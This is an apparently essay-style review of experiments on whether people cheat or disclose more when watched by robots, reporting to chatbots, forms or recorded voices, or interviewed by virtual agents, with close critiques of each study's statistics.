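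Two more groups took the test over a video call. One group saw live video of themselves in a corner of the screen, and 13.5% of those children cheated. The other group saw a cartoon child that moved two seconds late, and 32.4% cheated. Onishi and Kanakogi conclude that seeing oneself reduces cheating, but the evidence is borderline. An overall test of the three online groups gave p = .060. The comparisons between pairs reached significance (p = .036) with one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed exact test comparing 5 cheaters in 37 with 13 in 37 gives a p-value of about .056.

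The instructor also introduced the live video by telling children that this was how the adult saw them, which may have reminded them of the adult as much as of themselves. But the video showed them that the answer sheet was out of view, which should have made cheating feel safer. The drop in cheating is therefore hard to attribute to a greater fear of getting caught. It more likely reflects concern about how they looked, either to themselves or to the adult.

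### Choosing to be monitored

People in these experiments could not choose whether they were watched. Researchers at the National University of Singapore's business school offered that choice in a field experiment with more than 34,000 participants in nine countries, according to Human Resources Online's *When being seen matters*. Unobserved participants often overstated their chances of winning a prize. More than 85% of those offered monitoring accepted it, and those who accepted were much more honest.

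If about half of people lie when nobody can check, as Gerlach and colleagues estimated for die-roll tasks, an acceptance rate this high probably means that some of those who accepted would have lied in private. They may have wanted to show that they were honest, or felt that refusing would look like a confession.

The improvement in honesty is harder to interpret, because dishonest people have more reason to decline monitoring. Suppose 40 of every 100 people lie when unobserved, and 15 of those liars refuse monitoring. Even if monitoring changed nobody's behavior, only 29% of the remaining 85 would lie. The fair comparison is between everyone offered monitoring, including those who refused, and people never offered it. Any remaining difference could still arise because monitored people have more reason to expect their lies to be discovered. The article instead attributes the improvement to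 a desire to maintain a positive self-image.

### Robots that only look around

Robots let researchers put something with eyes and a body in the room without adding a person. For *Robot Presence and Human Honesty* (2015), Hoffman, Forlizzi and colleagues built a robot head from a tablet with two animated eyes on a motorized neck. They assigned 60 people in Pittsburgh, about 20 per group, to work alone, with the robot in the room or with a human experimenter in the room. The robot glanced around the room and sometimes at the participant. The experimenter did the same, following prompts from the same software. Neither could see the participant's screen.

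Participants saw a square full of dots for 1.25 seconds and had to say which half held more. In 84 of the rounds, choosing one side paid 10 cents and choosing the other paid 1 cent, regardless of which was right, though the instructions still asked for accuracy. Hoffman and colleagues measured cheating as the share of rounds with errors toward the better-paid side minus the share with errors toward the other side, so that honest mistakes would cancel out.

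This index was 0.286 for people alone, 0.199 with the robot and 0.201 with the experimenter. The robot seems to have worked as well as a person, but the evidence is thin. The difference between being alone and having company reached significance only when the researchers combined the robot and human groups and used a one-tailed test (p = .05). A two-tailed test would give about .10. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.12 either way on the comparison between robot and human, which is larger than the effect of having company, so the robot could have been much better or much worse than the person.

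Participants thought the robot had looked at them 46% of the time, compared with 27% for the experimenter, although both followed the same pattern. They also reported less guilt afterwards with the robot than with the experimenter (1.50 against 2.42 on a seven-point scale). They may have felt that the robot was watching them but not judging them.

In *Let's Be Honest*, Forlizzi, Saensuksopa and colleagues (2016) tested a similar robot outside the laboratory. They set out a tray of sweets marked "Reserved" in a university common area, with the robot, a person or nobody beside it, and ran three sessions of each condition. The robot swayed slightly, blinked and looked around at random. The person sat reading and avoided eye contact.

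Of the people who passed within two meters, 72% looked at the table when the robot was there, compared with 45% when the person was there and 34% when nobody was. Among those who looked, 7% took food when the robot was there (15 of 219), 2% when the person was there (2 of 95) and 8% when nobody was (9 of 106). Forlizzi and colleagues concluded that the robot had not prevented theft, because people doubted it could catch them and did not see it as a peer who could judge them. Some of what the researchers overheard supports this. One student told a friend that the robot wasn't listening, and another had a friend turn it around before taking a cookie.

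The session totals weaken that conclusion. Of the 15 people who took food beside the robot, 13 took it in a single session. In the other two sessions, 2 of the 117 people who looked took something, about the same rate as beside the person. People sometimes helped themselves after seeing someone else do it, so a few bold students could have led others to take food in that one session. Three sessions per condition are too few to show whether the robot was ineffective or one session was unusual.

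The result also depends on which people the percentage includes. Among everyone who passed, rather than only those who looked, 5% took food beside the robot and 3% did when nobody was there. The robot made people notice the sweets, which may have cancelled out any deterrent effect it had.

### Robots that talk and robots that react

Sofia Petisca, a psychologist, and several colleagues then tested what a robot needs to do besides look. They used a version of the die-roll task in which participants first choose the top or bottom of a die in their heads. They then throw a virtual die, see the result and report which side they chose. Opposite faces add up to seven, so one side is always worth four or more points and the other three or fewer. An honest person will report the better side about half the time. If people misreport a share *p* of their losing guesses, they will report the better side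 in a share *s* of throws, where

s = 1/2 + (1/2)p, which gives p = 2s − 1.

In *Cheating with robots* (Petisca, Esteves and Paiva, 2019), 72 people in Portugal made 20 throws each, with five euros for a high total. Some were alone, some had a robot head that stared at them silently, and some had one that gave the instructions and followed a script. *Human Dishonesty in the Presence of a Robot* (Petisca, Leite and colleagues, 2022) tested 123 people in Sweden, who each made 48 throws for an extra cinema ticket. In two of the groups, participants had the humanoid robot Pepper beside them, and it spoke after the 12th, 24th and 36th throws. It made only neutral remarks in one group, such as that the game was fun, and in the other it responded to the player's scores, which it received from the tablet.

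| Experiment | Condition | People | Better side reported | Estimated share of losing guesses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Alone | 21 | 59% | 18% |
| 2019 | Silent, staring robot | 26 | 53% | 6% |
| 2019 | Talking robot | 25 | 58% | 16% |
| 2022, last 12 throws | Alone | 41 | 76% | 52% |
| 2022, last 12 throws | Robot with neutral remarks | 41 | 72% | 44% |
| 2022, last 12 throws | Robot that reacted to scores | 41 | 60% | 20% |

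The 2019 paper concludes that the silent robot inhibited cheating and the talking one did not, but a direct comparison of the three groups found no significant difference (p = .355). The paper bases its conclusion on reports being significantly above 50% in the other two groups but not in the silent robot's group. Failing to detect cheating in one group doesn't show that it cheated less than the others. The silent robot also stood where it could see the screen, while the talking one faced the participant.

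Another problem was that every participant saw the same fixed sequence of 20 die rolls, in which the better side was on top only 8 times. An honest person who always guessed "top" would therefore report the better side 40% of the time, so an average near 50% could conceal some cheating.

The 2022 result is stronger. In the last 12 throws, people with the reacting robot cheated less than people alone (p = .005), while the robot with neutral remarks made no clear difference (p = .660). The most important comparison is between the two robots, and it gave p = .059 after correction for multiple tests. The thesis *Using social robots to encourage honest behaviours* (Petisca, 2020) reports p = .018 for the same participants when that pair is tested alone. Both p-values are for the same gap of 12 percentage points, which has a margin of error of about nine points.

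The thesis also gives results for each round. Reports of the better side fell from 67% in the first round to 57% in the last with the reacting robot, but rose from 72% to 75% among people alone. With the neutral robot, they fell from 69% to 65% and then rose to 71%. This timing is some of the best evidence in the robot studies, because the robot could not respond to anyone's scores until the first round was over.

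If a player scored 52 points or more in a round, the robot remarked that they seemed to be guessing most of the highest numbers, told them not to be a cheater, or called their luck unusual. Players who scored less heard only how far along they were. Someone who misreported half of their losing guesses would average 51 points, so many moderate cheaters probably heard no accusation in at least one round.

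The threshold also caught some honest people, because the researchers had set it to flag about 5% of honest rounds, based on a million simulated ones. With three checks, about one honest player in seven would be accused at least once. A robot that does this in an exam hall or an office would soon accuse many innocent people.

Images of robots have had less effect on cheating. Petisca reports that people working at home cheated as much with a video of a watching robot as without it. In *Cheating in the Presence of a Robot*, Esteves, Petisca and Paiva (2018) had 160 people play a dice game online, half of them with a moving picture of a robot. People cheated in general, but scores on a personality scale for honesty and humility predicted cheating only in the group with the robot.

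### Exam invigilators with and without a body

A screen image might still deter cheating if it responded to what people did. Mol and colleagues (2020) tested an avatar in virtual reality, but it only stared at participants and could not detect cheating. Ahmad and Refik built an invigilator that could respond (*"No Chit Chat!"*, 2022). It used a camera to estimate where each student's head was pointing and a microphone to pick up speech. It gave a spoken warning if a student looked toward a neighbor for about three seconds in total or if anyone talked. The invigilator was either Nao, a 58-centimeter humanoid robot, or an animated Nao on a screen.

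In the main experiment, 26 people worked in pairs on programming quizzes, once with a physical robot as invigilator and once with a virtual one. Each person had the answers to their partner's quiz on the back of their own, and more correct answers earned a larger voucher. Three people attempted to cheat with the physical robot and five with the virtual one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The amount of peeking was also similar, but participants talked about twice as often with the virtual invigilator (1.54 times on average, against 0.73), a significant difference.

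The physical robot may therefore have kept better order, but the experiment can't show whether either version reduced cheating, because nobody took a quiz without an invigilator. The experimenter also stayed in the room, facing away, and everyone knew a camera was recording them. Ahmad and Refik found that people who talked more received more warnings from the virtual robot. Because talking triggered the warnings, this finding does not mean that the warnings backfired.

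A separate online survey illustrates why opinions are a poor substitute for behavior. The 76 respondents watched short videos of both invigilators, and 68% preferred the physical one. Respondents also rated the quality of its invigilation higher, a difference that did not appear among the people who sat the quizzes.

### Does it matter that the onlooker knows?

These studies may suggest that people respond less to a humanlike body than to signs that the onlooker knows what they are doing. The 2022 experiment supports this most directly, because both versions of Pepper had the same body and spoke for the same length of time, but only one responded to the scores. The findings on the children on the video call and the students who kept up the appearance of work in front of classmates also fit. Hoffman's result does not, because that robot could not see the screen and may still have reduced cheating.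 However, participants could have been unsure what it could see, and the thesis suggests that a robot may deter people as long as they don't know its limits.

The effect of an onlooker's awareness is hard to separate from the risk of detection, because an onlooker can report only what it knows. Pepper told players that their scores looked suspicious, and a researcher was waiting outside with the cinema tickets. Petisca and colleagues doubt that fear of punishment explains the effect. Nobody could prove that any particular guess was false, and the researchers promised in the consent form that there would be no recordings. Players also felt about equally monitored by the two robots (4.61 and 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but this was measured with a single question, and even people alone in the room averaged 3.39. A better test would compare how people behave around a robot that reacts but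 demonstrably cannot report them and around a silent device that can.

The researchers lean toward self-awareness instead. On this view, the remarks made players see that they were cheating, which made cheating more damaging to their self-image. One of the remarks came from earlier research in which wording that evoked being "a cheater" reduced cheating, including online, so the words may work without a robot. The camera and self-image studies are compatible with this explanation, but their effects are either borderline or hard to separate from other causes.

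Concern about looking dishonest probably affects people's behavior less around robots than around other people. In Petisca, Paiva and Esteves's *Perceptions of people's dishonesty towards robots* (2020), 164 people rated how guilty they would feel about being dishonest toward various parties. On a six-point scale, they rated their guilt at 5.56 toward a friend, 4.09 toward a stranger, 3.93 toward the government and 3.14 toward a robot. Yet they considered stealing from a robot that sold snacks very dishonest (about 5.2, against 5.7 for a human seller). Asked why others would cheat robots, they mostly said that robots cannot understand or feel, or are merely machines. These answers concern imagined situations, but they agree with the low guilt in Hoffman's experiment.

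A robot's novelty could bias the results in either direction, because it may make people cautious at first or tempt them to test the robot, as some students did beside the sweets. Hoffman and colleagues expected people to start ignoring a robot once they discovered that it was there only to discourage cheating. The reacting robot's effect grew during the session, whereas an effect of novelty would have faded. However, each person met the robot only once, for about half an hour.

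No study has fairly tested whether a monitor's physical body itself affects cheating. Forlizzi's comparison of a person with a robot changed both the body and the ability to notice theft. Ahmad and Refik kept the invigilator's abilities the same and changed its body, but with 26 people and so little cheating, they could have missed even a large effect. In the 2022 experiment, the tablet that displayed the die had all the information Pepper used and could have shown the same remarks as text. No group saw them that way, so we can't tell whether the robot added anything.

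## Cheating when the report goes to a machine

The robots in the experiments above mostly watched people without taking their reports. Many automated systems, such as insurance chatbots and online expense forms, take reports but can't observe what really happened. These systems do nothing to catch liars, so any effect on honesty must come from what people feel or believe about them.

Theories make opposite predictions about whether people will lie more to a machine than to a person. In the earlier formula, replacing a clerk with a machine shrinks or removes the social-image term, which should increase lying. Media richness theory predicts more lying in channels that carry more human cues, because liars can use those cues to persuade. People who kept diaries of their lies reported being twice as likely to lie face to face as by email. But people use email and conversation for different things,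 so the diaries can't isolate the effect of the channel.

### Coin tosses reported to people and machines

Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, used a paid task to isolate the effect of reporting to a machine. In 2013 and 2014, an experimenter contacted 468 students in Zurich on Skype and asked each to find a quiet place, a coin, a pen and some paper. The students then opened an online survey, tossed the coin ten times and wrote down the results. A table showed which side would earn two Swiss francs on each toss.

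The students knew before they started how they would report. Some reported to the experimenter, either in a Skype call without video or in a Skype chat. Others filled in an online form or called an automated system that played recordings of the experimenters' voices. In every channel, they reported "heads" or "tails" for each toss. The researchers knew everyone's name, but they promised not to ask questions about the results, and nobody could prove that a student had lied.

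| Channel and year | People | Tosses reported as winning | Estimated share of losing tosses misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a person, 2013 | 85 | 53.5% | 7% |
| Chat with a person, 2013 | 86 | 55.9% | 12% |
| Online form, 2013 | 86 | 62.0% | 24% |
| Call to a person, 2014 | 67 | 54.0% | 8% |
| Call to a recorded voice, 2014 | 69 | 60.1% | 20% |
| Online form, 2014 | 75 | 61.3% | 23% |

The last column uses the same formula as Petisca's guessing task, since an honest group would win half its tosses. Over both years, students misreported 23.4% of their losing tosses on the form, about three times the 7.6% they misreported in calls to a person. This comparison changes both the listener and the medium, because students typed on the form but spoke in the call. When only the listener changes, the misreporting rate is about twice as high with a machine as with a person for typed reports,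 and about two and a half times as high for spoken ones. Both differences are statistically significant (p = .033 and p = .025).

The results for the call and the form hardly changed from one year to the next, which makes this experiment more convincing than most in the field. The average student earned only about 1.60 francs more when reporting by form than by call, so paying someone to answer the phone would probably have cost more than the extra cheating.

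In Protte and Mir Djawadi's summary, people are more dishonest toward machines, whether or not the machines have humanlike characteristics. The humanlike characteristic here was a recorded voice reading out prompts. Students misreported 20% of losing tosses to the voice and 23% on the form, but the margin of error on that difference is about 13 points, so the voice could have reduced cheating considerably or increased it.

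### Suspiciously lucky reports

An honest person has a 5.5% chance of reporting eight or more wins in ten tosses. Among students who reported to a person, 8.4% claimed eight or more, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. About 41% of each group reported six or seven wins. Maréchal and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of social-image concerns, with people who report to a person avoiding claims that would make the listener suspicious.

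Much of this pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that students misreported losing tosses at random, without thinking about how the total would look, and did so more often with machines. Given the average number of wins they reported, about 9% of those reporting to people and 19% of those reporting to machines would then claim eight or more wins. Reports of six or seven wins would also be about eight percentage points more common with machines. The data did not show this difference, but the margin of error on that comparison is about nine points. The pattern is compatible with social-image concerns but is weak evidence for them.

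The team also asked 156 people online to imagine reporting to the experimenter and to the recorded voice. They expected to care much less about making a good impression on the voice, by about 1.5 standard deviations. On average, they guessed that the students had reported 7.3 wins to the voice and 5.9 to the experimenter. The actual averages were 6.0 and 5.4. They got the direction right but expected a gap more than twice as large as the real one, which is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people to imagine lying to a machine.

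### Who chooses the machine

In a second experiment, Maréchal and colleagues let 380 new students choose how to report. Everyone first tossed a coin ten times and reported the results on a form. They then tossed it ten more times, wrote down the results and chose whether to report them a few days later by form or by calling the experimenter. Half chose each option. The first report gives a rough measure of dishonesty, because a high total is more likely to be false.

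Participants were about four percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win in their first report (p = .005). Dishonest people therefore seem to know that lying to a person would be less comfortable, so they avoid doing so. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that companies could screen customers by offering both channels and auditing those who choose the form.

Auditing everyone who chose the form would be a crude way to screen for cheating. The result implies that about 46% of students who first reported five wins would choose the form, compared with about 66% of those who reported ten. A company with similar customers would audit half of them and still miss a third of the most suspicious ones. Dishonest customers would also have a reason to call once they learned that choosing the form led to an audit.

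The researchers randomly invited a quarter of the students to make the second report, and 88 did. Those who had chosen the form misreported about 32% of losing tosses, compared with 19% for those who had chosen to call. As in the Singapore study of voluntary monitoring, this gap combines the effect of the channel with differences between the people who chose it. Even the callers cheated more than twice as much as students who had to call in the first experiment, so choosing to speak to a person doesn't show that someone is honest. Maréchal and colleagues suggest that practice may have increased cheating, or that honest students were more likely to drop out.

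### When a form does as well as a person

*Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024) complicates the idea that removing the person causes the cheating. Participants privately made a random draw that determined their pay, then reported the result to a chatbot or a human. The researchers also varied how strongly the chatbot or human showed signs of agency, roughly the capacity to act and respond for oneself. These signs made people more honest with humans but not with chatbots. Participants were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a human.

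*Man vs. Machine* (Biener and Waeber, 2020), an earlier version of the work, fit the simple account better. It found the least honesty toward a chatbot that couldn't show agency and the most toward a human who could. The result for the form is harder to explain. If people cheat whenever no person receives the report, they should have cheated more on the form than in the human chat, as they did in the coin-toss experiment.

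A chatbot may make lying easier than a form does. People fill in forms for taxes and official applications, where they expect someone to keep a record and may expect a penalty for lying. A chatbot imitates a conversation, and a false statement to it may feel more like part of a game. If so, a company that replaced its claim form with a chatbot could get more false claims, even though neither involves a person.

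It's also possible that the human in the chat didn't seem very present. A stranger typing short messages can look much like software, and Biener and Waeber found that people were more honest when the human showed signs of agency. In the coin-toss experiment, students had spoken or written to the experimenter a few minutes before reporting, so they had good reason to believe a person was there.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem. In the coin-toss experiment, students reported 6.1 percentage points more wins on the form than in the human chat, with a margin of error of 5.3 points. The true gap could be less than one point, which another experiment could easily miss. Even if the gap is the full 6.1 points, an experiment would need about 130 people in each channel to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and more if each person reported one draw instead of ten tosses. Maréchal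 and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments that found no significant difference between reports by telephone and by computer.

The evidence therefore better supports the narrower claim that people are more honest when a person is clearly paying attention to them. Replacing an attentive clerk with a chatbot will probably increase cheating, but replacing a clerk who barely seems present with a form may not. In the taxi example, the chatbot restored five dollars of the social-image cost that the web form had removed. Neither experiment gives good evidence that a real chatbot would restore even that much.

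### Studies of customers and AI service agents

Marketing researchers have studied dishonesty toward AI in shops, restaurants and insurance claims, mostly by asking people what they would do in an imagined situation. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies in which people were more inclined to behave unethically toward AI systems and robots than toward humans, and expected to feel less guilty about it. Giving the machine humanlike features reduced the unethical behavior. The researchers concluded that people's beliefs about machines' warmth, competence and ability to detect cheating did not explain the result.

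Espartel, Rohden and Araújo argue in *No one is watching* (July 2026) that people cheat more when reporting to a machine because they feel less judged. In their pilot study, 94 British residents read about Sam, who had lost luggage worth 500 pounds and could claim up to 1,500 without proof. On average, participants predicted that he would ask for 726 pounds if an employee handled the claim and 807 if an AI did (p = .042). The pilot measured what people expect of someone else, which may differ from what they would do themselves.

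In three further studies, participants imagined buying a 1,000-pound laptop with a 10% coupon. The shop's customer service, either an employee called Alex or a chatbot, gave them a 30% discount by mistake. Participants could report the error or keep the extra 200 pounds. This is only loosely a test of cheating, because keeping quiet isn't a false report, although the order confirmation included a note that the discount was inconsistent with the shop's policy.

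In the first of the three, 128 people rated on a seven-point scale how willing they would be to keep the money. The average was 5.41 with the chatbot and 4.74 with Alex (p = .048). Participants worried less about making a bad impression on the chatbot than on Alex, and those who worried less were more willing to keep the money.

In the next study, the researchers told some of the 241 participants that the company would never notice the error and others that regular audits would find it. People were again more willing to keep the money when dealing with the chatbot (p = .034). However, the published averages of 6.56 and 5.87 cannot be right, because the spread reported around them is larger than a seven-point scale allows.

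The last study, with 196 people, found a smaller difference in willingness (p = .070). When participants had to choose between keeping the 200 pounds and reporting the mistake, the type of agent made no significant difference (p = .43). This choice was also hypothetical.

Each of these results is weak alone, but combining the test statistics from all four studies gives an average difference of about 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). The gap between the recorded voice and the human call in the coin-toss experiment was about 0.36. The effect therefore has the same direction and roughly the same size in the imagined and paid studies. It may not have the same cause, because Alex differed from the chatbot in more than being human. Alex apologized and replied personally, while the chatbot followed an "automated protocol". Participants may have felt grateful to Alex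 or worried that Alex would be held responsible for the missing money.

Espartel and colleagues also tried to make people feel more judged by asking half the participants in the last study to write about a time they worried about someone's opinion of them. The exercise didn't make either the chatbot or Alex seem more judgmental (Alex's ratings were 3.07 with it and 3.16 without). The researchers conclude from the chatbot result that people must believe an agent can judge them, but the exercise may have been ineffective, in which case it can't show that machines are different.

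How a company presents its AI may also affect how people behave toward it. *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* reports a field study and four scenario experiments in which people behaved worse toward an AI presented as a servant than toward one presented as a partner. The proposed reason is moral disengagement, in which people find excuses that make bad conduct seem acceptable. Espartel and colleagues found no evidence that this explains why people behave differently toward AI and human staff, but it could still explain why they treat an AI servant worse than an AI partner.

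### Which explanation fits best?

People may lie more to a machine because the lie seems to hurt nobody. That could explain some of the results with Alex, but it can't explain the coin-toss result, because the researchers paid the winnings in every channel and so lost the same amount from each lie. People may treat others worse through a machine even when there is an obvious victim. In a large preregistered experiment with two-player economic games, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair and less trustworthy when ChatGPT made the other player's decisions, even though the outcome still affected a human.

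There is little evidence that people cheat more when a machine only receives their report because they expect a lower chance of being caught. If students had feared that a person would catch them, cautious students should have cheated relatively more with the machines. They did, but the difference was not significant (p = .138), and one general question about willingness to take risks is a crude measure of caution. In the laptop study with audits, if people were more willing to keep the money with the chatbot than with Alex because they thought it was less likely to notice, a warning about audits should have narrowed that gap. The gap was about the same whether or not the company would find the error (p = .952 for a change in the gap).

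People might also believe that lying to a machine is more common or more acceptable than lying to a person. Biener and Waeber conclude that perceived norms of honesty and social image matter more when the listener is human. But machines don't seem to weaken norms in general. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 Americans a costly and pointless rule. Participants had similar beliefs about whether others would follow it, and whether others thought people should, when ChatGPT set the rule and when a person did. Nobody in that experiment reported anything to ChatGPT, so people may still have looser norms about lying to it.

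That leaves guilt and social-image cost, which are hard to tell apart. Guilt is part of the self-image cost, since a person can feel it even if nobody else knows. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to expected guilt, while Espartel and colleagues attribute it to expected judgment. Someone who expects a clerk to think badly of them probably expects to feel guilty too, so a study that measures only one of these expectations may attribute the other's effect to it. The abstract of *No one is watching* lists guilt among the explanations ruled out, but the paper reports no test of it in any experiment.

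A better experiment would vary who learns about the lie and when. Some participants would report to a machine, knowing that a named person would read the report the next day. Others would hand a sealed report to a person who would never open it. If people care about their social image, the named reader should make them more honest and the person taking the sealed report should not. If they feel guilty about lying in front of someone, the reverse should happen.

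In the coin-toss experiment, the experimenters knew all the students' names and handled the payments, so someone could see what each student had claimed even when the claim went through the form. Students still cheated more on the form than when they reported to a person. They may not have thought about who would see their totals, or they may have found it harder to lie to someone listening than to someone who would read the lie later. If an organization replaces its clerks with a chatbot, having staff read the transcripts might therefore not restore the lost honesty.

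### Do humanlike features help?

Findings on whether humanlike machines make people behave better differ largely by study method. Kim and colleagues found in a scenario study that humanlike features improved behavior, and other scenario studies also report that a machine's appearance matters. The paid experiments found no clear benefit from a human voice or from signs of agency in a chatbot.

One reason may be that people reading a scenario know little about the machine beyond its description. If the description emphasizes how humanlike the machine is, they may infer that they should treat it like a person. When real money is at stake, people have a reason to remember that it is a machine. The features also differed, in that a recorded voice gives no evidence that the machine has understood anything, while someone reading about a humanlike assistant can imagine that it understands everything.

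Biener and Waeber's experiment is the better test of that second possibility, because their chatbot could show signs of agency and people were still no more honest with it. Petisca's robot did seem to reduce cheating, but it commented on suspicious scores rather than only recording reports. The evidence from paid experiments gives companies little reason to expect that a name, a face or a pleasant voice will make customers' claims more honest.

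Newer systems could change this conclusion. The recorded voice in the coin-toss experiment dates from 2014, and Biener and Waeber first reported their results two years before the release of ChatGPT. A current model can ask a sensible follow-up question and remember the answer, which could make people feel that something is paying attention. These abilities could also make lying more tempting, if people enjoy seeing which lies the model accepts.

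The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues is the closest recent evidence, although it measured how people treat a partner rather than whether they lie. People behaved worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, but not when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or a language model. If the same holds for lying, the possibility that a person is there might make people honest, but fluent conversation won't if they know they are talking to a machine.

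Repeating the coin-toss experiment with a current voice model would test this directly. One group of callers would know they were talking to a machine, another would know it was a person, and a third would not know which. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the recorded voice and the human. If the newer voice closed half of that gap, detecting the remaining half would take about 480 people in each group.

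## What people disclose to chatbots and companions

People who lie more readily to a machine for money may also tell it embarrassing things they would hide from a person. Both can happen if people care less about how they look to a machine.

Take the employee with the 40-dollar taxi claim again. Let *m* be how much the listener's opinion matters to her, from 1 for a human down to 0 for a blank form. Self-respect and the expected penalty are worth 25 dollars to her whoever takes the claim, and the discomfort of lying to the listener adds 20*m*. She lies when

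40 > 25 + 20*m*.

Now suppose that she drinks too much and a clinic asks her about it. Nobody pays her to lie, but the truth is embarrassing. Say the embarrassment costs her 40*m*, and honesty is worth 25 dollars to her because she would get better treatment and dislikes lying. She hides the drinking when

40*m* > 25.

With a human listener, *m* is 1, so she is honest about the taxi and hides the drinking. With a chatbot, *m* might be 0.25. She then lies about the taxi, because 40 is more than 30, and admits the drinking, because 10 is less than 25. Concern about the listener's opinion discourages both the lie and the admission, so weakening that concern makes her less honest about the taxi and more honest about the drinking.

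She may also worry about who else will find out. If she thinks the clinic's chatbot shares its records with her employer, and that this would cost her 20 dollars on average, then admitting the drinking costs 30 dollars and she hides it from the chatbot too.

### Computers, paper forms and interviewers

Researchers have compared what people tell computers and interviewers since the late 1960s. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments and found that people disclosed more on computers, by 0.33 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.62 compared with face-to-face interviews, which means the typical person at a computer disclosed more than about 73% of people who faced an interviewer. Compared with paper forms, the difference was 0.20, and the typical person at a computer disclosed more than about 58% of people who used paper. Most of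 the increase in disclosure therefore seems to come from removing the interviewer, which paper forms also do.

The difference was about twice as large for sensitive questions, such as those about drug use or mental health (0.35), as for other questions (0.16). The cost account predicts this, because people find it no easier to tell a harmless truth to a machine than to a person.

The effect varied widely across studies, and the average falls to 0.21 without the six most extreme ones. It shrank over time, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to a significantly lower figure in those from 1992 to 1994. Weisband and Kiesler suspected that early users had an "illusion of privacy" that faded as computers became familiar, but the effect was no smaller in students than in other adults, even though students probably knew computers better. Some early programs didn't let people change their answers,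 so part of the extra disclosure may have been accidental.

*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) compared computers only with paper forms. It pooled surveys from 1991 to 2010 with a total of 125,672 participants, mostly adolescents and young adults. The table shows the share of people who admitted a behavior on a computer divided by the share who admitted it on paper, which the paper calls an odds ratio.

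| Behavior | Computer relative to paper | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All sensitive behaviors | 1.19 | 1.11 to 1.28 |
| Substance use | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.26 |
| Sexual behavior | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.51 |
| Delinquency | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
| Having been a victim | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.20 |

If 20% of people admit something on paper, about 24% would admit it on a computer. The evidence is weaker for delinquency, the category closest to cheating, because chance could explain the difference there. In the American samples, the estimated ratio comparing computer with paper was higher when people answered alone (1.61) than when others were taking the survey nearby (1.18).

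The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of personal question. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a later set of meta-analyses, found almost no difference between computers and paper on scales of personality and psychological symptoms. That makes sense for personality traits, which few people find embarrassing, but if computers help by making disclosure less embarrassing, people should have reported more symptoms on them.

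These studies mostly treat more admissions as a sign of more honesty. That is usually reasonable, since people tend to underreport behavior they are ashamed of. Gnambs and Kaspar cite research in which smoking rates from surveys were up to nine percentage points lower than rates from biological tests. But some of the additional admissions can be careless or exaggerated answers.

### Does it help to think a human is listening?

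Unlike a form, a talking machine can respond with sympathy, which might encourage disclosure, but it might also make people feel judged. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014) tested in *It's Only a Computer* whether people's beliefs about such a machine affect what they disclose. They recruited 239 adults for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen, who asked about sleep and other symptoms, nodded and expressed sympathy.

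The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing the interviewer's lines. Separately, they varied whether a person really was choosing the lines.

People who thought the interviewer was automated were less afraid of its judgment than people who thought a person controlled it (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6, p = .03). They also described themselves less flatteringly on a questionnaire that measures how hard people try to make a good impression (p = .05). Whether a person was actually in control made no significant difference to either result, so the differences seem to have come from the belief that someone was listening.

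The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports an effect on fear of 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.39. The team also excluded participants who did not believe, after the interview, what they had been told about who controlled the interviewer. Judging by the published numbers, this removed about 64 of 218 people. Excluding people for what they concluded during an experiment can undo the random assignment, because the two groups may no longer be alike.

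These results also measure how people felt about disclosing, and the conference paper has no direct measure of what they disclosed. According to Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, a journal article from the same project, led by Gale Lucas, found that people disclosed information more openly when told they were speaking only to a computer. However, the researchers had no medical records to check their answers against.

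Lucas's team later studied soldiers, who have a reason to hide symptoms because their official health form becomes part of their military record. Open Minds' *Virtual Interviewer Helps Veterans Disclose Post Traumatic Stress Disorder* reports that a virtual interviewer helped them disclose symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The first of two studies had only 29 participants, but it also included an anonymous version of the form. This helps test whether soldiers might tell an avatar more simply because they expect no effect on their careers.

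### Why a "human" chatbot can draw longer answers

A 2025 experiment in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* found the opposite of what Lucas's team had found. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults each chatted with two identical chatbots that followed the same script. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. People wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting.

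The topics may explain part of the conflict. The health interview asked about symptoms that many people would rather hide, while both chatbots asked about fairly neutral matters, such as work, social life and personal goals. When people have little to be embarrassed about, they benefit little from talking to a machine that doesn't judge them, and they may say more to someone who seems interested.

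Expected empathy supports the same conclusion. Participants rated Sam as more capable of feeling, and talking about a bad week is more rewarding if the listener might care. But people felt safer with Lucas's virtual interviewer when they thought it was automated, even though it expressed the same sympathy either way. A caring listener probably helps most when the speaker has little to fear from being judged.

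The two experiments also measured different things. Participants wrote less to D12, but their answers to it expressed stronger emotion, so longer answers may not be more intimate. For example, "I drink every morning" is four words long but reveals more than a long paragraph about a training plan. Neither experiment measured whether the answers were accurate.

Most participants in the 2025 study suspected that Sam, too, was a chatbot. The researchers take this to mean that a human name and introduction affect people even when they don't believe they are talking to a human, but participants may have responded as they thought the researchers wanted. Lucas's team excluded people who doubted what they were told, which makes the results even harder to compare.

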